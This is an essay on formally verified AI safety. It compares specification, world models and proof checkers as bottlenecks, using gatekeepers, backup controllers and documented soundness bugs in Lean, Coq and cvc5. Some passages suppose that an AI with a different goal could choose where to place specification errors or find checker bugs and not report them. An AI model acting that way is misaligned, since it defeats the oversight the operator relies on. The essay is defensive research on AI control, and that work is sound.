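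The third row's scores depend on the AI's ability to find proofs as well as on the quality of the specifications. Yang and colleagues counted a specification as good only if the AI could prove that it accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. Human-written specifications passed the first half of that test only 30.5% of the time because the AI failed to find the proofs, so a perfect specification writer would have scored about 30%. Gemini's 28% is close to that. About a fifth of its specifications failed because they didn't compile.

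The same researchers also improved one component at a time. Giving the models human-written specifications raised the average success rate by 5.1 percentage points, and a stronger prover raised it by 3.1. So specification was a slightly tighter constraint than proving for those late-2025 models.

The 98.8% score on CLEVER is the share of specifications that the agents themselves judged to be a reasonable reading of the task, although the researchers inspected the work. CLEVER's own, stricter rule requires a proof that the AI's specification is equivalent to a human-written reference, and the best agent met it on only 42% of the tasks.

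### When the reference is wrong

Much of that gap came from the human-written references. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Many references were too permissive. In another 13 tasks, the prose allowed more than one sensible reading, and the AI chose a different one from the reference.

A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the prose it formalizes. CLEVER's tasks are short functions with worked examples, but experts still wrote unfaithful statements for about half of them. Specifications for a power grid will probably contain errors too, even if safety engineers review them more carefully than researchers review a benchmark.

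Proving that two specifications are equivalent is only a partial remedy. If both specifications contain the same mistake, the proof can still succeed. Sosso and colleagues point out that two specifications also count as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one.

### Forbidding regions of states

A common reply is that safety needs much less than a full account of what people want. The specification can forbid some states of the system, with a margin for error. An operator who isn't sure whether harm begins at a shortfall of 10 could also forbid a shortfall of 9.

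This works well when harm comes from a physical quantity crossing a limit, but the margin raises the certified risk. In the battery example, one unit raises it from 3.9% to 5.9%, so an operator with a 5% ceiling would have to refuse the schedule. That unit still wouldn't have been enough, because the hospital actually lost power at 8.

Some conservative rules are too strict to use. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, which would rule out a battery controller. Ammann wants to be able to limit the risk of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This baseline is better for a grid because storms cause blackouts anyway, but the world model must then also predict what would happen if the AI did nothing.

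The approved list for the DNA synthesiser removes the need to define harm. But a chatbot restricted in the same way could say very little, because nobody can approve every useful sentence in advance.

### Specifying the whole system

Sometimes a component has no usable specification but the system around it does. For example, a self-driving car has a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can specify correct recognition. But the requirement that the car must not hit anyone is fairly easy to state. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing the specification at this level and letting tools infer what each component must contribute.

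This removes an obstacle to specification, but the proof still has to connect the pedestrian on the road to what the network reports. The world model must therefore describe how often the network misses people, and in what light and weather. If someone assumes that the network never misses a pedestrian for more than half a second, the car's safety depends on that assumption. A team that adopts this approach should expect world modelling to become its bottleneck.

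### A backup controller that can always recover

Another reply is to prove very little about the AI's plan. The system has two controllers, a capable one that nobody fully trusts and a simple backup that people understand. The proof shows only that the backup can still bring the system to safety. Ammann lists this design, with a runtime monitor to switch between the two, among the systems that ARIA hopes to certify.

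Suppose the backup for the battery region is power bought from a neighbouring grid. The power takes half an hour to arrive, and until then the shortfall may still rise by 1 every 15 minutes. After that, the shortfall falls by 1 at every step. The grid is unsafe at 10, so the backup must be triggered at a shortfall of 7 or below, since from 7 the shortfall can reach 9 at most. The shortfalls up to 7 are the *recoverable* states.

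Every 15 minutes, the system does the following:

1. The AI proposes a command for the next 15 minutes.
2. The gatekeeper works out the highest shortfall that the command could lead to.
3. If that shortfall is 7 or less, the gatekeeper releases the command, because the backup can still take over afterwards.
4. If it is 8 or more, the gatekeeper blocks the command and starts the backup at once, while the current state is still recoverable.
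5. When the shortfall has dropped to a comfortable level, such as 3, the AI may try again.

The region starts with a shortfall of 2, and every released command leaves it in a recoverable state, so the shortfall never reaches 10. This holds whether the probability of a rise is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.9. At 0.4, the backup is needed at least once in about 13% of runs.

The AI's ordinary job now needs no formal specification. The cost and fairness of its schedules affect how much people like them, but not whether the proof holds. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose a detailed rulebook for the conditions the designers planned for and a smaller core specification that a backup system enforces in other conditions.

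But somebody still has to specify the core. If harm begins at 8, the backup starts too late, and the proof is as misleading as before. The specification may also leave out the harm that the backup itself causes. An AI that kept driving the shortfall up to 7 could force the region to buy expensive power every day without breaking any rule. The backup also needs a sound world model, since a storm that raises local demand might also bring down the line to the neighbouring grid.

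The design is most useful when a system moves gradually towards danger and a known action can bring it back. Like a runtime monitor, it helps little when the first mistake cannot be undone.

### Counterexamples for people to judge

AI can also help people find out what they meant. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could criticise a draft specification or generate cases where two drafts give different answers. For the sorting routine, the AI might show the programmer [3, 1, 3] and ask whether [1, 3] is an acceptable output. A programmer who answers no has discovered, without having to read any logic, that the routine must keep repeated numbers.

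Lahiri reports an experiment with one such system, TiCoder, which generates several programs from one request, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. But the study was small, and it used short benchmark problems where people can recognise the right answer at a glance, whereas an engineer may need days to decide whether a simulated week on the grid is acceptable.

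The AI's questions also depend on which drafts it thinks of. If every draft omits the hospital, the drafts all agree and the AI asks nothing about it. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of the tasks where it had failed to match the reference. The reference was sound for 24 of those tasks, and at least one of Claude's readings matched it in only 9 of them.

### Whether anything can replace the checker's verdict

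A proof checker gives a definite answer that doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Programs can answer some questions about specifications in the same way, such as whether a draft compiles, whether it rejects a list of known wrong outputs, or whether it is equivalent to another draft. These tests catch many mistakes, but they only compare one written object with another, and what matters most is whether the specification matches what people intend. Lahiri concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

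The VeriContest work shows the difference in practice. Lean checked all 1,325 proofs. The team also had to restate 1,007 existing specifications in another formal language, which is much easier than writing them from scratch. Test suites could validate 658 of the restatements. For nearly all of the others, the team relied on AI reviews, which in some groups covered only a sample. The reviews found no errors and may well be right, but they are opinions, unlike Lean's proof checks.

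This makes retries less valuable for specifications than for proofs. If an AI fails 39 times and then finds a proof, the checker identifies the good attempt, but if it writes 40 specifications, somebody has to choose among them. The lack of such a checker also limits training, as it does for world models, because developers need examples or human answers to grade specifications.

AI will probably get much better at writing specifications. Lahiri notes that GPT-4 wrote considerably better ones than GPT-3.5. But if an AI's specifications are right 98% of the time, the operator doesn't know which 2% are wrong, and an AI whose goal differs from the operator's could choose where to put the errors. People therefore have to remain responsible for the specification even if AI drafts every line.

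### Whether specification is separate from world modelling

A specification can mention only what the world model represents, so someone may have to extend the model before writing a rule. Until the grid model has a variable for the hospital, the AI can't even produce a counterexample in which the hospital loses power. Adding that variable is modelling work, although the specification is the reason for doing it. Similarly, if a formal model describes only a sorting program's inputs and outputs, nobody can write a rule about its running time until someone adds a way to count steps.

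Dalrymple and colleagues note that the model also depends on the specification, which determines the detail the model needs. A rule about total demand requires one number, while a rule about the seriously ill requires data on where they live. A team that writes the model first may include many details that no rule uses and leave out the ones that matter most.

The specification and the world model are still worth separating, because you can have either without the other. Sorting needs almost no model of the outside world, yet people get its specification wrong. And even with a perfect model of the grid, the operator wouldn't know how many blackouts a year are acceptable, or whether a village should lose power more often so that a city can pay less. Ammann leaves such questions to the people affected and wants better ways for them to deliberate and combine conflicting preferences.

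After a failure, it is useful to run the world model on the action that caused it. If the model predicts the harmful event and the specification allowed it, the specification was at fault. If the model has the right variables but predicts a different outcome, the model was at fault. If the model has no variable for the event, the team has to fix both the model and the specification, and it makes little sense to argue about which is the bottleneck. Nearly all serious chatbot failures are of this last kind.

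### Signs that specification is binding

Specification is likely to be holding a project back when several of these are true:

- An empty output, a constant or a decision to do nothing satisfies the specification, although it would be useless or harmful.
- Correct answers that somebody has deliberately damaged still pass.
- Experts object to an action that has a valid proof, and they agree with the model about what the action will do.
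- Two competent people turn the same paragraph into different formal rules, and each can defend their version.
- A stronger AI scores better on the formal measure while users become less satisfied.
- Proofs arrive within minutes and then wait weeks for someone to confirm that they prove the right thing.
- The only available specification is a description of what the existing code does.
- The backup controller keeps the system inside its limits, but people complain about what it does to keep it there.
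- Nobody has the authority to set the risk ceiling, or the people who bear the risk had no part in setting it.

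## Judging whether the checker and its assumptions are the bottleneck

The proof checker looks closest to finished of the four components. One careful person could read the 300-line Metamath checker in an afternoon and then rely on it for proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a proof "auditable", since anyone who doubts it can run the checker again.

This is a good argument for trusting the checker, but a checker only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Most of the trusted base consists of those assumptions, the computer that runs the checker, and the match between the proof and the equipment. In 2026 people also found, often with help from AI, that some widely used checkers would accept false proofs.

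### Checking a five-line proof

Suppose the AI wants to send a battery command and must prove that one power line stays within its rating. It may use three statements:

- A: The command is at most 2 megawatts.
- B: If the command is at most 2 megawatts, the line carries at most 350 amps.
- C: If the line carries at most 350 amps, it is within its rating.

The checker has one rule: from "X" and "if X then Y", a proof may conclude "Y". The AI submits this proof:

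| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The command is at most 2 megawatts | A |
| 2 | If the command is at most 2 megawatts, the line carries at most 350 amps | B |
| 3 | The line carries at most 350 amps | Rule, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | If the line carries at most 350 amps, it is within its rating | C |
| 5 | The line is within its rating | Rule, from lines 3 and 4 |

For lines 1, 2 and 4, the checker compares the text with A, B and C, symbol by symbol. For line 3, it looks up lines 1 and 2 and confirms that line 2 has the form "if X then Y", where X is line 1 and Y is line 3. It checks line 5 the same way, confirms that it is the statement the gatekeeper requires, and accepts the proof.

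A faulty proof might start from "the line carries at most 350 amps" and use B to conclude that the command is at most 2 megawatts. The checker rejects this because the rule only allows inferring the "then" part from the "if" part.

The checker would accept the same pattern with nonsense words in place of the electrical ones, so it can't verify that B is true of the real line or that A describes the real command. If the gatekeeper checks a proof about 2 megawatts and then forwards a command for 20, the proof is valid but doesn't apply to the command that was sent. The code that turns the command into statement A is therefore part of the trusted base.

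Checkers for large proofs need more rules. Lean's core checker, called the *kernel*, also has to handle definitions, calculations and types of object that users define. These features make proofs much shorter, but they also give the kernel's programmers more chances to make a mistake.

### The logic and added axioms

An *axiom* is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Every logic starts with a few, and users can add more. Rute (2025) warns in a discussion among Lean users that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". By that rule, ten axioms would make a proof about a thousand times as hard to trust. This seems too harsh for axioms that mathematicians have used for a century, but not for new ones added by an AI.

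Axioms that contradict each other are especially dangerous. Suppose two teams contribute to the grid model, and one rates a line at 400 amps while the other rates it at 350. If both ratings are axioms, then 400 = 350. Subtracting 350 gives 50 = 0, and dividing by 50 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any number shows that every number equals 0. The AI can now prove that every line carries no current, whatever the batteries do, and a perfect checker will accept the proof.

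*How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on the forum for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), lists libraries with incompatible axioms among the known causes of false results. It also mentions that Coq accepts AI-written proofs that use commands to skip a step, unless somebody filters them out.

The theorem can also contain a contradiction. Rute mentions proofs with inconsistent variables placed before the theorem. For the battery, an AI might prove that a schedule is safe for every starting shortfall that is both below 2 and above 10, which is true because no such shortfall exists.

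One way to show that the assumptions don't contradict each other is to find a concrete behaviour, such as yesterday's record of the grid, that satisfies all of them at once. They may still be wrong about how the grid will behave in the future.

### The checker's own code

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the 22 July release notes from Lean (2026). That bug let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel make it accept a proof of anything. Such programs already had cruder ways of doing this, and the bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from dishonest sources.

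The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The nearly century-old conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof exploited the way the kernel handled nested types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

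This bug did affect comparator. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, had also accepted the false proof. The Lean (2026) notice of 28 July explains that nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and that a single proof can exploit both.

Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Machine Logic mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, which the seL4 team used. Red Hat's bug tracker describes one that entered Coq in version 8.20 and lasted until Rocq 9.2.0. The kernel is supposed to reject recursive definitions that might never finish, but it accepted some in which several functions call one another. A user could then define a number equal to itself plus one. Subtracting the number from both sides gives 0 = 1, which lets the user prove anything.

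Large automated tools have more places for bugs than kernels do. One such tool, cvc5, is an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check could invalidate the verification of some cryptographic programs. If a project accepts a solver's answers without proofs that a small checker can confirm, the whole solver becomes part of the trusted base.

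In December 2025, Rute wrote that cases of AI exploiting quirks in Lean had been rare. AI may be exposing faults that have been there for years, so the discoveries since then don't mean that checkers are getting worse. Finding a fault helps when somebody reports it, but an AI with a different goal from the operator's could also find one, and it would have a reason not to report it.

### The compiler, the runtime and the hardware

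The proof for a verified program usually covers only the code that programmers wrote, not the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it.

In April 2026, Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. The main result, quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), was that the application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. But on kirancodes.me, Gopinathan describes two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

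One bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its data as 2^64 − 1 bytes. When the runtime adds room for a header, the total is too big for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading archives, which used the listed size without checking it. An attacker could use this second bug to make the program stop working.

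Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function for extracting part of a string, not in the kernel. The firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Hardware can also cause errors. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. A checker with perfect code could have accepted a false calculation when running on that processor.

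### Where verified systems have failed

A proof also depends on assumptions about the program's environment, such as the network it uses or the processor it runs on. Two studies looked for bugs in finished verified systems and recorded where each bug was.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that let several computers keep copies of the same data. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and used a *fuzzer*, a program that creates unusual conditions, such as network packets that arrive twice or out of order. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others, and reported what they found to the developers.

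"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three such systems. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server replace new data with old.

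Three more bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading after the message that verification had finished with no errors, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It could therefore approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The researchers discovered this because the prover, a 64-bit program that came with 32-bit libraries, was crashing. The last two bugs were in specifications. One of IronFleet's specifications allowed a server to carry out the same request twice, although the actual server didn't. The developers disputed that this was a bug, because they understood the requirement differently.

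The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols in more than eight months of study. By contrast, known bugs in mature unverified systems included many protocol errors.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with randomly generated programs. Their tool, Csmith, writes a C program that can have only one correct result. Several compilers translate the program, and if one translation gives a different result from the others, the compiler that produced it probably has a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. One of these was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct.

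CompCert had eight bugs that produced wrong code and a handful that made it crash. Six of the eight were in the front end, which had no proof. The other two came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers down to −32,768, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432. The assembler later caught the mistake. In every other compiler, the team found errors in the middle part, which rearranges code to make it faster, but it found none there in CompCert. This is strong evidence for the proofs, because Csmith mainly targets that part and the team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert.

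| Location of the bug | Three distributed systems | CompCert (wrong code only) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols or optimisations | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code and its assumptions | 11 | 6 |
| Description of the processor | Not examined | 2 |
| Specification of what the system should do | 2 | 0 |
| Verification tools | 3 | Not examined |

These counts suggest that false assumptions and unverified code cause most failures, and that errors in proofs a checker has accepted are very rare. Many of the false assumptions are mistakes in a world model, even though the "world" is a network or a processor, which people understand far better than a power grid or a human reader.

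The table probably understates specification errors, because Csmith can't detect a mistake that every compiler shares, and reviewers can miss a requirement that the designers also missed. The table contains little evidence about faults in the core of a checker, since Fonseca's team excluded the verifier's core, the operating system and the hardware from the study. The counts also don't measure severity. One bug in a build tool can invalidate every proof in a project, while a crash in a shim may affect one server.

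Both studies also involved ordinary developers. An AI that looks for false proofs would make checker bugs more important than they have been so far. Attacks by people provide some reassuring evidence. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including seL4, survived sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

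### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Even if a proof is valid and its assumptions are true of the design, Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can know that the proof describes the machine in the laboratory. A thorough inspection would require the design documents and might require taking the machine apart, which would also show the inspector how to attack it. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such guarantees need continuous physical inspections, and doubts that leading AI companies would agree to them.

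In the 2025 reply to critics, Ammann proposed using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that people can trust not to have been tampered with. For the program, this could work as follows:

1. The proof identifies the program by its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program.
2. A chip in the device holds a secret key and computes the hash of the program that the device is running.
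3. The buyer sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash.
4. The buyer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one in the proof.

The random number prevents a dishonest device from replaying an old answer. If somebody opens the case, a tamper-resistant chip can erase its key so that it can no longer sign anything.

This answers the software question for buyers who trust the chip, its manufacturer and whoever issued the key. It leaves part of the objection unanswered, because a battery controller could run the right program while its meter is connected to the wrong line. Somebody has to inspect the wiring at installation and after repairs.

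Dickson is right that auditing a physical guarantee requires on-site inspection, but the inspections can be narrower than he suggests. If a separate gatekeeper checks every command, inspectors need to examine the gatekeeper, the meters and the connection to the battery, but not the AI's weights. An AI company might accept this more readily than an inspection of its source code. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann also lists *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can show that a valid proof exists without revealing its contents, but says existing methods still need to be adapted.

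### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedies are procedural. The gatekeeper can run the checker in a separate process that receives only the finished proof, which would have blocked the first of the two Lean attacks. It can also require an explicit acceptance, so that a crash counts as a refusal. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the verification tools by giving them incorrect programs, in the same setup that produces the final software. Their tests caught two of the three tool bugs.

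Axioms are also easy to audit. One suggestion in the Coq forum discussion is to automatically reject any proof with a skipped step or an axiom outside an approved list. Somebody has to maintain the list, which could take a lot of expert time for a grid model. An audit finds only declared assumptions. When somebody exploited the Coq bug with the non-terminating definitions, the proof assistant's report showed no axioms. Contradictory conditions inside a theorem don't appear as axioms either, so a person or another tool has to look for them.

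A second checker takes more work, because somebody has to write and maintain it, but it adds redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both would accept only one false proof in a million.

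Yang, Chen and colleagues provide some support for this, since they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. But an attacker can use a different bug in each checker, as Kumar's proof did with the kernel and nanoda. If it takes a month to find a bug in each checker, it may take only two months to defeat both.

Second checkers are still worth having. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes list soundness bugs that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Lean's developers have promised to invest in more independent checkers. When checkers disagree, people also know where to look for a fault, although the operator loses a useful action if the second checker wrongly rejects a valid proof.

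The remedy that takes the most work is to verify the checker itself by proving that its code accepts only what the rules of its logic allow. CompCert's results suggest that this would remove most programming errors from the part that the proof covers. But another checker has to accept that proof, and the developers have to update it whenever they change the code. The proof also assumes the rules of the logic. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so users always have to take the logic partly on trust. Careful reading may be nearly as good for a checker of 300 lines, but verification seems well worth the work for one as elaborate as Lean's kernel if a power grid will depend on it.

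### Fast checkers for many AI agents

ARIA wants many AI agents to build proofs together very quickly. Ammann's thesis calls for proof checking that runs in parallel, close to the AI that writes the proofs, and rechecks only what has changed. Each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database, and the copies would synchronise later. Any theorem in the database would be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms".

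If the gatekeeper relies on the database's record that a theorem has passed, the trusted base grows to include the code that stores results, merges copies and decides what to recheck. Suppose one agent proves that a schedule is safe for a line rated at 400 amps, and another corrects the rating to 350. The system must then withdraw the first agent's theorem and everything that depends on it. Or suppose one agent proves P by assuming that a colleague has proved Q, while the colleague proves Q by assuming P. Each proof passes in its own copy of the database, but together they are circular and establish neither P nor Q. The code that merges the copies must detect this.

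In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues warned that verifiers were becoming distributed systems, with results cached on many machines. IronFleet's build tool, for example, could send work to a cluster, where a prover running out of memory might be silently recorded as a success. Rare errors become common when a system runs many checks. If it wrongly records a success once in a million checks, a person who runs 50 checks a day will see the error about once in 55 years. A fleet of agents that runs 10 million checks a day will see it about ten times a day, and other agents can build on each false theorem.

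However, using a faster system does not have to enlarge the trusted base. The agents can use the fast system while they search, and the gatekeeper can then recheck the whole final proof with a small, slow checker. An error in the fast system then only wastes effort. If the final proof has a million lemmas and each takes a hundredth of a second to check, the final check takes just under three hours. That is too slow for a battery command due in 15 minutes, but fast enough for a general theorem that the operator proves in advance.

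Neural certificates are harder to handle this way. Ammann wants the checker to stay "small and trusted", but the program that verifies the neural network may be large and complicated. That program becomes part of the trusted base unless its search also produces a proof that a simple checker can verify.

### Signs that the checker or its assumptions are binding

Some of these signs point to the checker and others to what surrounds it:

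- The certified risk is clearly below the risk in simulations of the same world model. A sound certificate can be loose, but it can't be too optimistic.
- The AI suddenly proves something that experts believe to be false, or settles a famous open problem in a few lines.
- One checker accepts a proof and another rejects it.
- A false statement that somebody planted as a test gets through.
- Nobody can give an example of a situation that satisfies all the axioms.
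- The gatekeeper treats "no error reported" as acceptance, or relies on stored results that nobody has rechecked.
- Investigators trace incidents to drivers, file readers or network code next to the verified part.
- The operator installs checker updates weeks after the developers publish a soundness fix.
- A regulator accepts the theorem but has no way of telling whether the installed device matches it.

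## Choosing what to work on first

A team usually has to choose its first task before it has any refusals, incidents or failed proofs to learn from. It can still run the test as a thought experiment by asking how much a perfect version of each component would improve cost, assurance or reach. The answers differ a lot between applications.

### A security-critical network component

The best evidence about whole verified systems under attack comes from DARPA's HACMS programme, which tried to build vehicles that nobody could hack remotely. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how, at the start of the programme, a "Red Team" of professional attackers got six weeks with each vehicle and all of its source code. They connected to a quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

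The researchers then rebuilt the software. According to DARPA (2025), they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines using formal methods. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory safe, which rules out many common attacks.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

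The Red Team came back for another six weeks and failed to break in.

Real vehicles also contain software that nobody has verified, so the researchers next added a camera application running on Linux, which the seL4 kernel kept apart from the security-critical code. This time the Red Team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition and attacked during a flight. They destroyed the camera application but couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing set up its Little Bird helicopter similarly, and at the end of the programme the Red Team attacked it in flight with two test pilots on board. DARPA reports that this attack also failed. The Potomac Officers Club reports that hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference failed to take over the quadcopter too.

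These are impressive results, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, probably because its maker cared more about keeping somebody in control than about keeping strangers out. Ordinary authentication might have stopped the first attack without formal methods. The Linux test is better evidence, because the separation that held is exactly what the seL4 proofs cover. The rules also excluded attacks on the hardware, and a proof about messages that arrive can't prevent someone from jamming the radio.

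For a component like the quadcopter's message handler, proof search used to be the cost bottleneck. AI can now do much of that work, so the bottleneck is probably moving to specification and review. Most of the remaining risk lies in the trusted base, especially the hardware and the unverified code nearby. Reach is seldom a problem for new software, since its world model only has to describe a processor and a network, but it can be a problem for old software. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, partly because someone first has to work out from the code what it was supposed to do.

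The verified compiler CompCert took three person-years, compared with thirteen for seL4. One likely reason is that a compiler's specification is short, requiring only that the translated program behave as the original allows. Another is that CompCert consists of more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof. A team choosing its first component should look for a short specification and parts that can be proved separately.

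### Control of an electricity grid

"Grid control" covers several jobs with different bottlenecks. Ammann lists the firmware in power electronics separately from planning which generators and batteries to use. The firmware is much like the HACMS software, so the same assessment probably applies to it.

For the battery schedule, the world model is the bottleneck in the assurance sense. In the worked example, the certificate was already exact, but a small modelling error multiplied the risk by five. Modelling is probably the cost bottleneck as well. Engineers know the equations for power lines, but demand changes with the seasons, tariffs and new equipment, so somebody has to keep the model up to date.

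For a neural network that controls the grid second by second, proof search is the bottleneck in the reach sense, because even a learned certificate may take too much computation to verify.

This assessment rests on calculations for a simplified region and on engineering judgement, so it deserves less confidence than the one for HACMS. It still suggests starting with the backup controller, because an operator can look in equipment ratings, contracts and past records for the limits its proof needs.

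### A pharmaceutical supply chain

The start-up HASH and Oxford's computer science department lead SAILS, an ARIA-funded project on AI for supply chains (HASH, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025). The team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies for HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

The interviews describe planners who keep much of their reasoning in their heads, including when a rule may be bent. The data they need sits in separate systems, which they connect with spreadsheets and improvised scripts. They also routinely overrule their planning software because they know its flaws, such as a consistent bias in some markets or the omission of a tariff that everybody expects.

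One of HASH's proposed uses shows why an accurate world model matters more than proving. In this example, a vaccine must stay between 2°C and 8°C. It is now at 6.5°C, and the world model predicts that it will warm by 0.25°C an hour. The AI proposes sending it to a cold store four hours away. At the predicted rate, it would arrive at 7.5°C, so proving that it stays within the limit takes one line of arithmetic. But if the vaccine actually warms by 0.4°C an hour, it arrives at 8.1°C, and somebody has to decide whether it is still fit for use.

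The specification is difficult too. HASH's draft criteria for this system include never recommending an action that increases the risk of leaving the temperature range. Read literally, this forbids a slightly riskier route to a hospital that has run out of the vaccine. The system must also always detect temperature problems correctly, but checking the AI's recommendations can't ensure this because it depends on the thermometers. For a system that manages suppliers, HASH requires that quality issues not go unaddressed, which an AI could satisfy by just opening a ticket for each one. HASH wrote these criteria for a general audience and will presumably tighten them, but they still need a lot of work.

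A small model may also leave out the harm. The research lab Ink & Switch gives the example of a surge in vaccine demand during a labour shortage, when a sensible decision at one site can cause failures several tiers down the supply chain. A model of that site alone would be unsound because it would omit those failures.

How hard the modelling is depends on the product. Demand for paracetamol averages out over millions of people, much like demand for electricity. For therapies made from a patient's own cells, HASH reports that forecasting and stockpiling mostly don't work, so the model has to follow each patient's material through every step. But the most important rule, that each patient gets their own cells back, is easy to state. I expect a useful guarantee of this rule long before one about delivery times.

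World modelling therefore looks like the main bottleneck in all three senses, with specification close behind. But the interviews record what professionals complain about, so they would miss problems with theorem provers those professionals have never used. HASH is also building software for this market, and part of its work so far uses synthetic data. Only a trial on a real supply chain can show whether proving becomes difficult once the model is good enough.

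### A general-purpose assistant

A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a model of the chatbot's readers, and nobody has either. Specification and world modelling are therefore jointly the bottleneck in the reach sense. The labour and remaining-risk senses hardly matter until somebody can start on the proof.

A narrower guarantee is more realistic. An assistant that runs programs can only act through the computer it runs on, and a verified partition can limit what the assistant reaches. The HACMS attackers are a reasonable stand-in for a hostile AI, since they could run anything inside the Linux partition. The same design could provably prevent an assistant from accessing other users' files, but not from giving bad medical advice.

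The restriction has to apply to whatever carries out the action. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that an AI that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody repeatedly asks it for the next action and passes each answer to a robot. A gatekeeper on the robot still works in that case, but a promise that the assistant is "only a tool" is weak protection.

| Application | Cost | Assurance | Reach | Evidence |
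|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network component | Once proof search, now probably specification and review | Hardware and unverified code | Specification, for old software | Strong: repeated attacks on working vehicles |
| Electricity grid | Probably the world model | World model | Proof search, for fast neural controllers | Modest: calculations and expert judgement |
| Pharmaceutical supply chain | World model, especially scattered data and unwritten rules | World model, then specification | World model, where suppliers' data is missing | Modest: interviews, but no trial |
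| General-purpose assistant | Too early to say | Too early to say | World model and specification together | Arguments, with no working example |

### What each view would do first

People who disagree about the bottleneck would start with different work.

| Priority | First three tasks |
|---|---|
| Provers | Test current AI on unpublished software and physical systems; train it to find invariants and certificates; make proofs arrive before the action is due |
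| World models | Design a language that can express uncertainty; write an audited model of one narrow domain; test it on records of bad days |
| Specification and review | Collect rules from the people affected, including unwritten ones; build tools that show them counterexamples; have a second team formalise the same rules |
| Checkers and hardware | Attack the checker with false proofs; add an independent checker; build tamper-resistant devices that tie each proof to a machine |

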